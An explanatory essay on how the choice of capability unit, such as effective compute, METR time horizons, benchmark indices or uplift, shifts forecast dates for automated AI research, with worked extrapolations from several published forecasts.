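# How the choice of capability unit changes forecast dates for automated AI research

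## What is being forecast, and how a trend becomes a date

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems. People at AI companies choose research questions, write code, run experiments and interpret the results, and AI systems do a growing share of this work. Some forecasters try to predict when AI could do it without those people. They care about the date because such AI could help build its own successors, which might make progress very fast.

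Most of these forecasts are made the same way. The forecaster picks a capability unit, which is a scale for measuring AI progress, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The forecaster then fits a trend to past models and extends it until it crosses a threshold, the level they judge to amount to automated research. Different units give different dates, sometimes years apart. But the dates are often not worth comparing, because they are for different events.

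### The milestones

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The forecast behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), uses a demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. A company has one when 5% of its computing budget can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The milestone covers only coding, so the AI has to implement experiments but need not decide which ones are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed additional time for reaching the required number and speed of agents, with a median of four months and an 80% interval from two weeks to two and a half years.

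The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a simulation of AI progress, has a weaker headline milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). An AC using 5% of a company's computing budget could do as much coding on its own as the company's human coders could without AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that people still contribute after this point, and that the test compares an all-AI workforce with an all-human one.

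The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have research taste, which is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the April 2025 work, a SAR had to match the best researchers sped up 30 times and copied 30 times over. Since December 2025 it has only had to match the best researchers, so SAR dates from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

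In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, forecasts when AI will automate more than 99% of AI R&D tasks. He doesn't separate coding from research taste. Kwa assumes that people remain the bottleneck on whatever AI can't yet do, so automating a fraction f of the work speeds it up by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks gives a factor of 2, and automating 99% gives a factor of 100. The fraction follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms). It approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the forecast needs a cut-off. The choice of cut-off matters a good deal because, with Kwa's range for the steepness of the curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes between 30 and 16,000 times more effective compute.

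Measuring automation as a percentage also requires a list of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has drafted a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, with each task rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Splitting the tasks differently, or weighting them by hours worked, will give a different percentage for the same AI.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines full automation of AI R&D by the effect of losing the human staff rather than by a list. AI R&D counts as fully automated when firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra admits is arbitrary. Cotra also names three related milestones. At "adequacy", AI can make at least some progress alone. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, and at "supremacy", the people are a net burden. Cotra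 guesses that adequacy will arrive within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year of that. Cotra argues that, for anyone who expects these milestones soon, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem on a larger scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey with median forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two similar-sounding questions. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues also find that some people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, disagree widely about dates.

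A "forecast date" for a single milestone can be any of several statistics. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspapers that compared the group's earlier most likely year with a newer model date, which was a different statistic, and that mistook one author's parameter settings for another author's view. Forecast dates can also be conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates don't account for any deliberate slowdown.

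### From a trend to a date

An extrapolation needs a present level, a rate of growth and a threshold. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, then after n doublings it stands at the present level times 2 to the power n. Setting that equal to the threshold and solving for n gives the number of doublings still to come, and so the date:

date = today + doubling time × log2(threshold / present level)

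An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. Suppose the horizon at 50% success is 16 hours today and the threshold is 2,000 hours, about one working year. The horizon must grow 125-fold, which is just under seven doublings. At four months per doubling, Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026, this takes about 28 months. At seven months per doubling, METR's original figure for 2019 to 2025, it takes about 49 months.

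The inputs don't all carry the same weight. The present level and the threshold sit inside a logarithm, so being wrong by a factor of two about either costs a single doubling time, while an error in the doubling time stretches the whole wait in proportion. Thresholds do damage anyway, because forecasters disagree about them by far more than a factor of two. Lifland and Jurkovic both started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median threshold was a month and a half of work and Lifland's was ten years. Put into the formula, with a work-year of 2,000 hours, the first gives late 2028 and the second spring 2031. (Their published medians came out earlier, since their simulation also let growth become faster than exponential and let AI speed up its own development.)

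### Five families of unit

Forecasters have used five main families of capability unit.

- Effective compute measures what went into a model, counting better algorithms as if they were extra computation.
- Time horizon measures the tasks a model can finish, in hours of human work.
- A composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), condenses scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model.
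- An arena rating comes from people's votes between two models' answers to the same question.
- Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work, with 1x meaning no help; company revenue often appears beside it as another sign of usefulness.

The arithmetic for forecasting a date depends on the type of scale. A bare ranking of models is an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them, so there is no slope to extend. ECI and arena ratings are interval scales, on which distances are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. The wait on such a scale is the distance to the threshold divided by the points gained per year. A "doubling" of the score is meaningless, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change the ratios between scores but not the distances. The doubling formula needs a ratio scale. Hours, dollars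 and computation are ratio scales because they have a true zero.

Uplift is nearly a ratio scale, except that "no help" is 1 rather than 0. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore extrapolate uplift minus one. With Kokotajlo's medians, uplift rises from 2x today to 20x at AC, so uplift minus one rises from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and ends in May 2028. Using the same doubling time without subtracting one would give a date almost five months too early.

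Multiplying a capability measure by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, keeps a straight-line trend straight. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) takes it as an axiom that these changes leave every qualitative statement about the measure's growth intact. Taking the measure's logarithm, however, turns an exponential curve into a straight line and a straight line into a flattening curve.

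### Why the unit changes the date

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues dated one milestone, SAR, with several simple extrapolations. Extrapolating research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. The share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and employees' reports of their uplift gave mid-2028.

A change of unit by itself cannot move a forecast date. If a trend crosses its threshold in March 2029 on one scale, and we convert the data, the trend line and the threshold to another scale on which better models still score higher, the converted line also crosses the converted threshold in March 2029.

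But forecasters rarely convert the trend line to another scale. They plot the data on the scale they prefer and draw a straight line, which would usually be curved on a different scale. An invented example with three years of data shows the effect.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Doublings since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 2 | 120 | 32 hours | 5 |

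The threshold is 2,000 hours, which is 10.97 doublings above one hour. One forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon (the last column). The best-fitting line rises by 2.5 doublings a year and reaches the threshold in year 4.5.

The other forecaster notices that the index has gained exactly 10 points a year and extends that line. To find the threshold in index points, this forecaster needs a conversion. Write x for the number of ten-point steps above 100; the quadratic through the three points is then

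doublings = 0.5x² + 1.5x

which reaches 10.97 at x = 3.42, an index of about 134. At 10 points a year the index gets there in year 3.4. The measurements and the threshold are the same, and the dates are a year apart.

Redrawing each forecaster's line on the other's scale shows where they disagree. The second forecaster's steady index implies 2, 3 and then 4 doublings of the horizon in successive years, which is superexponential growth (each doubling takes less time than the one before). The first forecaster's steady doublings imply that the index's growth slows to between 6 and 7 points in the third year and to fewer than 6 in the fourth. One more year of data would largely settle which is right, since the first forecast gives a horizon of about 160 hours in year 3 and the second gives 512. The two dates would have agreed if the conversion between index and doublings had also been a straight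 line. The quadratic is also open to doubt, because it is based on no data above 32 hours and the forecast extends it to 2,000 hours.

The same is true of real measures of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating for players. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is roughly exponential when measured in odds. The paper finds little agreement on which scale is the natural one for AI as a whole, or on whether there is one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly says that exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

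The straight line is one problem, and another is that on some units nobody can say where the threshold lies. Hours of human work and uplift are anchored scales, whose values mean something outside the test, so a forecaster can argue about how many hours or what speed-up an automated coder (AC) requires. Even that argument may not be resolved, since the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. A score of 170 on an index, or 1,600 in an arena, has no such meaning, so anyone forecasting in points has to take a threshold from an anchored scale, and every doubt about that threshold carries over. In the AXRP interview, Lifland regards this as unavoidable until forecasters have a trend they broadly agree on how to extend and some agreement on what its levels mean.

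Different units also draw on different data, so converting between them can't remove all the differences. An arena rating reflects which answers voters like, and uplift reflects how a particular company's staff work. Even within one unit, results can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's set of tasks. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling and with the same threshold, choosing one set of tasks over the other moves the forecast date by about 17 months.

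## Effective compute

An AI model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer with better algorithms or data can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Effective compute multiplies training compute by this gain in efficiency, so twice the FLOP at four times the efficiency gives eight times the effective compute.

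Forecasters usually count effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of 10, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3. Multiplying factors means adding OOMs, so 2 OOMs of extra hardware and 1 OOM of efficiency make 3 OOMs of effective compute.

Forecasts of this kind predate time horizons and the ECI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with that year's algorithms, based partly on how much computation the human brain performs. In a 2023 report for the same organisation, Tom Davidson estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them.

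### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can estimate training compute from hardware and running time, but they have to infer efficiency. The usual method is to fix a level of capability, find the models that have reached it over the years, and see how fast the compute they used has fallen. If the first model to reach some benchmark score used 10^24 FLOP and another reached it two years later with 10^23, efficiency rose tenfold, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also holds training compute fixed and measures how much capability rises each year.

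The results are very uncertain. Companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks saturate quickly, so a trend line may be based on only a few models. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

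Effective compute also depends on some other measure of capability, such as a benchmark, because researchers need one to judge that two models are equally capable. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in August 2026, when it made ECI the default display for its model, in which ECI is a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute. Forecasters therefore can't avoid the problems of benchmarks by using effective compute.

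The choice of measure matters, and it differs between papers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects estimates that hold performance on image classification or text prediction fixed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use METR's time horizon. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks.

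| Measure of equal capability | Efficiency gain per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 2.5x | Tadepalli |
| Predicting text | 2.7x | Tadepalli |
| Time horizon | 3.5x | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 16x to 60x | MIRI |

The rows cover different models and years, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole spread. The interval around the time-horizon figure alone runs from about 2x to 37x.

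A forecaster who takes the rate from one row and the threshold from another will get the wrong date. Suppose the threshold is 5 OOMs away, measured with the text-prediction estimate, and training compute grows 4.5x a year. With that estimate's efficiency gain included, effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year and the wait is 4.6 years. Using an efficiency gain of 16x a year instead cuts the wait to 2.7 years. But if efficiency has been rising that fast, past models were also further apart in OOMs than the forecaster thought, so each OOM added less capability and the threshold is more than 5 OOMs away.

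The definition also treats the efficiency gain as a single number, the same at every scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the gain depends on scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When the results are extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the combined gain from all the innovations in the study exceeds 20,000x, with the switch to Transformers contributing 72% of it in logarithmic terms. That extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. If it holds, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from running a few old ideas at larger scale, and slower growth in compute would slow efficiency gains too. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that capabilities recently improved for a year without much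 growth in training compute, which is some evidence against this, but thinks better data explains the improvement more easily.

### Counting OOMs to 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast in this unit in June 2024. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI will do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Aschenbrenner counts the orders of magnitude gained from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), then estimates how many more he expects in the following four years.

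| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |

The past compute figures come from Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. For efficiency, Aschenbrenner assumes a trend of half an OOM a year and allows for GPT-3 having been mostly a larger GPT-2. His best guess for future efficiency gains is 2 OOMs, so a total of 5 requires the full 3 OOMs of compute, which he calls only plausible. If training compute grew 4–5x a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, it would gain 2.4 to 2.8 OOMs in four years, so his total was slightly above the trend.

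The count excludes a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which covers techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use that let a model use abilities it already has. Aschenbrenner cites a survey in which such techniques were equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute on many benchmarks. That is 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs, or 7 to 14 months of progress at his forecast rate.

On this view, the OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took AI from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. A similar number of OOMs should produce a similar jump, to the level of someone who can outperform PhDs. Unhobbling should also turn the chatbot into an agent that works alone for weeks. Such an agent could do most remote jobs, including AI research.

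The weak step is the assumption of a similar jump in capability. The labels "preschooler" and "high-school student" rank the models, but they don't show that the distance between them equals the distance from high-school student to AI researcher. Aschenbrenner can point to scaling trends that have held over more than 15 OOMs, but those trends describe pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text), and nobody knows what loss an automated researcher requires. Counting OOMs therefore measures how fast effective compute is growing, but the estimate of how much more is needed rests on intuition.

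Aschenbrenner partly concedes this by arguing that people should be uncertain about the number of OOMs rather than the number of years. But uncertainty about OOMs still leads to uncertainty about dates. At five OOMs in four years, or 1.25 a year, counting from the end of 2023, the trend reaches 3 OOMs above GPT-4 in spring 2026, 5 OOMs at the end of 2027, and 8 OOMs in spring 2030. The dates for higher thresholds are much further apart, because Aschenbrenner expects growth to slow sharply after the early 2030s, when spending can't rise much further. If growth fell to a quarter of an OOM a year after 2031, the trend wouldn't reach 12 OOMs until the end of 2039.

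His date may still be right, since some of the extrapolations Lifland and colleagues made from other units in November 2026 also gave 2027. But a reader in 2024 couldn't have used the OOM count to justify preferring 5 OOMs to 8.

### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues avoid guessing a threshold in OOMs by linking compute to time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective training compute, though they leave open how. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so 3x a year is half as fast as 9x a year. The first step of their derivation is then

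horizon growth = ε × (training compute growth + efficiency growth)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second step explains efficiency growth. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of ideas, in which A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that a company spends on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate for A proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

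Finally, they assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a company's research compute. All three quantities then grow at the same rate, and

horizon growth = ε × (1 + λ/β) × research compute growth

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, which implies that ε was constant. If ε stays constant, horizon growth will be proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

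The team checked that ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well over about four OOMs of training compute (an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently each model was trained). The estimated ε was 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and most of the horizons are imputed from benchmark scores. The points also level off slightly at the top. Allowing for that lengthens the delays, so that a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

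Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projection, as the press reported it in September 2025. Under this projection, compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because those horizons are shorter today, so more of their growth has to happen after 2028.

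For the same reason, the delay depends heavily on how fast horizons grow before the slowdown. With a horizon of 16 hours and a threshold of 2,000 hours, halving compute growth after two years lengthens the wait from 28 months to 32 if horizons initially double every four months. If they initially double every seven months, the rate behind the paper's simple trend, the wait lengthens from 49 months to 74.

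OpenAI has since raised its plans. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030, and a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The two figures may not cover the same things. But the horizon forecast depends on the growth rate of compute, not its level. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 at $50 billion, triple that of 2025. If spending starts at $50 billion and totals $856 billion over five years, it grows by an average of about 1.6x a year, compared with 1.45x for the February figure. Even the larger plan implies much slower growth than the 3x in 2026, though cheaper chips would offset part of the slowdown.

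The slowdown was not projected to start until about 2028, so spending in 2026 can't show whether it will happen. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) describes spending accelerating sharply in the second half of the year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4x a year, faster than OpenAI's, so a forecast based only on OpenAI's figures may understate growth at the leading company.

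The seven-year delay also depends on ruling out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues rule it out by making experimental compute the only input to algorithmic progress, so adding AI researchers has no effect in their model. They say the model holds only until such a feedback loop begins. This seriously limits its use for forecasting automated research, because automation would supply the labour that the model omits. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that research staff grew 1.6x a year, and AI labour could grow far faster.

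Tadepalli makes nearly the opposite choice, modelling AI labour and leaving out experimental compute. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. In his model, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. The seven years are best read as the delay if compute is the bottleneck, and whether it is remains an open question.

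### Kwa's model of automated work

Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, includes labour and also offers a way to locate the threshold. Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8. He dropped time horizon as an input, partly because a single parameter governing its growth could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The model has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

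f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_half))

The first equation gives how fast software efficiency, S, improves. L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. Dividing by 1 − f reflects Kwa's assumption that people are the bottleneck. When α is zero, labour drops out and the equation has the same form as the one Whitfill and colleagues use.

In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that links effective compute (C × S) to the share of tasks automated. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets the steepness of the curve, with automation rising from 50% to 73% when effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v). Kwa chose the logistic because it is the simplest curve of this kind, and because beyond the halfway point each step in capability automates a roughly constant fraction of the remaining work.

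| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share automated, f, in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further software gains, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute, C | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slower |

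These inputs imply a distance in OOMs, which Aschenbrenner's argument lacks. From 37.5% automation, the middle of Kwa's range, solving the second equation for 99% gives a distance of 3.3 OOMs if 1/v is 1.5, 6.3 OOMs at the midpoint of 2.85, and 9.3 OOMs at 4.2. Compute growth of 2.6x a year and software growth of 5x a year multiply to 13x, or 1.1 OOMs a year. At that constant pace, 99% automation arrives around the start of 2029 for the shortest distance, in autumn 2031 for the middle one, and in spring 2034 for the longest. Kwa's simulations also let automation speed up research and let compute growth slow after 2029. Their median is 2032 (he gives both the middle and the end of the year).

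Kwa deliberately made three conservative assumptions: capability doesn't grow superexponentially, AI never automates all of the work, and tasks can't substitute for one another, so abundant AI coding doesn't make up for a shortage of something only people can do. But Kwa also combined labour and compute in a form that would let unlimited compute produce unlimited progress, which shortens the forecast.

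The date is most sensitive to β and 1/v. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and the median moves into 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. Labour's share matters little, because labour and compute both grow quickly in the model. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses. Better values would need evidence such as repeated studies of how much AI speeds up researchers. He doubts that the model can be tested on the past, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

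## Time horizons and the threshold for automated research

Kwa left time horizon out of that model, although he was a lead author of the 2025 paper that introduced it. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calls METR's plot of time horizons against release dates "the most famous chart in AI". Forecasters like time horizon as a unit because it is based on hours of human work.

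### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Converting data to another format by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

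To find out how long each task takes people, METR first pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Timing the original suite took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

AI agents, which are models with software that lets them run commands and use tools, then attempt the same tasks. Each agent made about eight attempts at each task in the original study, and METR now uses six. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure, so for tasks with a graded score it sets a pass mark based on human performance.

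Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to this decline for each agent:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task and σ is the logistic function, as in Kwa's later model. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, the part inside σ is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

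horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

If a model's chance of completing a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), then h is its 50% time horizon, and its 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's first estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first horizon is 5.5 times the second, which implies a β of about 0.81. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

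The forecast date therefore depends on the success rate a forecaster requires. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons double about as fast as 50% horizons (every 204 days, compared with 207), so the gap between them doesn't close over time. If that gap stays the size it is for GPT-5, requiring 80% success instead of 50% at the same threshold adds 2.5 doublings, or 17 months at seven months per doubling.

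The shape of the curve may explain some of this gap. With only two parameters, the curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Together, the largest changes would shrink a 5.5-fold gap to 1.8-fold, which is less than one doubling.

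A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on each two-hour task, because results vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also counts only work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

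### How the doubling time changed with the tasks

In the original paper, the 50% time horizon doubled every 207 days from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Adding models from the rest of 2025 shortened the doubling time to 196 days on the same task suite.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the suite to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, which gives two sets of doubling times for largely the same models.

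| Models included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trends in the first row match partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so both start from the same three points. In the other two rows, the new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. Leaving out the 2023 models shortens it by about a third, whichever suite METR uses. Newer models thus account for more of the difference than new tasks do, though the period since 2024 is short and includes few models. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had noticed faster growth before the tasks changed, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gives a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

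The new tasks made the trend steeper mainly by lowering the estimates for old models. On the old suite, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, a gap of 5.7 doublings. On the new suite, their horizons were 3.5 and 320 minutes, a gap of 6.5 doublings. About 0.6 of the extra 0.8 doublings comes from GPT-4's lower estimate. METR also replaced the software that runs the tests, but found this had little effect.

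METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 with a newer task suite, TH2. TH2 adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The doubling time across the 1.1 and TH2 suites is 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information for the figure.

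The headline doubling time has therefore fallen from seven months to 3.6, or from 196 days to about 110. Dropping the models from before 2023 accounts for 31 days of the drop, and the tasks added in January account for another 34. The remaining 21 days come from new tasks and new models together, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed. The figure of 110 days lies between the two that METR gave in January for recent models on Time Horizon 1.1, so a forecaster already using those figures had little reason to change the growth rate in November.

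Errors in the human times affect the level of the trend more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating those times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling at most. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the times for those tasks too short and the slope wrong too. The long tasks are also the least well measured, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1.

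Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared this with its length. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises almost linearly with the logarithm of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was in the range where difficulty barely rises, so the trend since 2023 probably includes some easy doublings.

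### The latest horizons

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about one work week |

The figures from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Time Horizon 1.1, which had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite, so the worked example below starts from 16 hours.

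Growth in 2026 was faster than the long-run trend implied. In January, Cotra expected a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours. By early March, after the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week, or 40 hours, is at about the 80th percentile of the January forecast.

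### Which horizon would mean automated research

Forecasters disagree about the threshold by a factor of more than a hundred, and some doubt that there is one.

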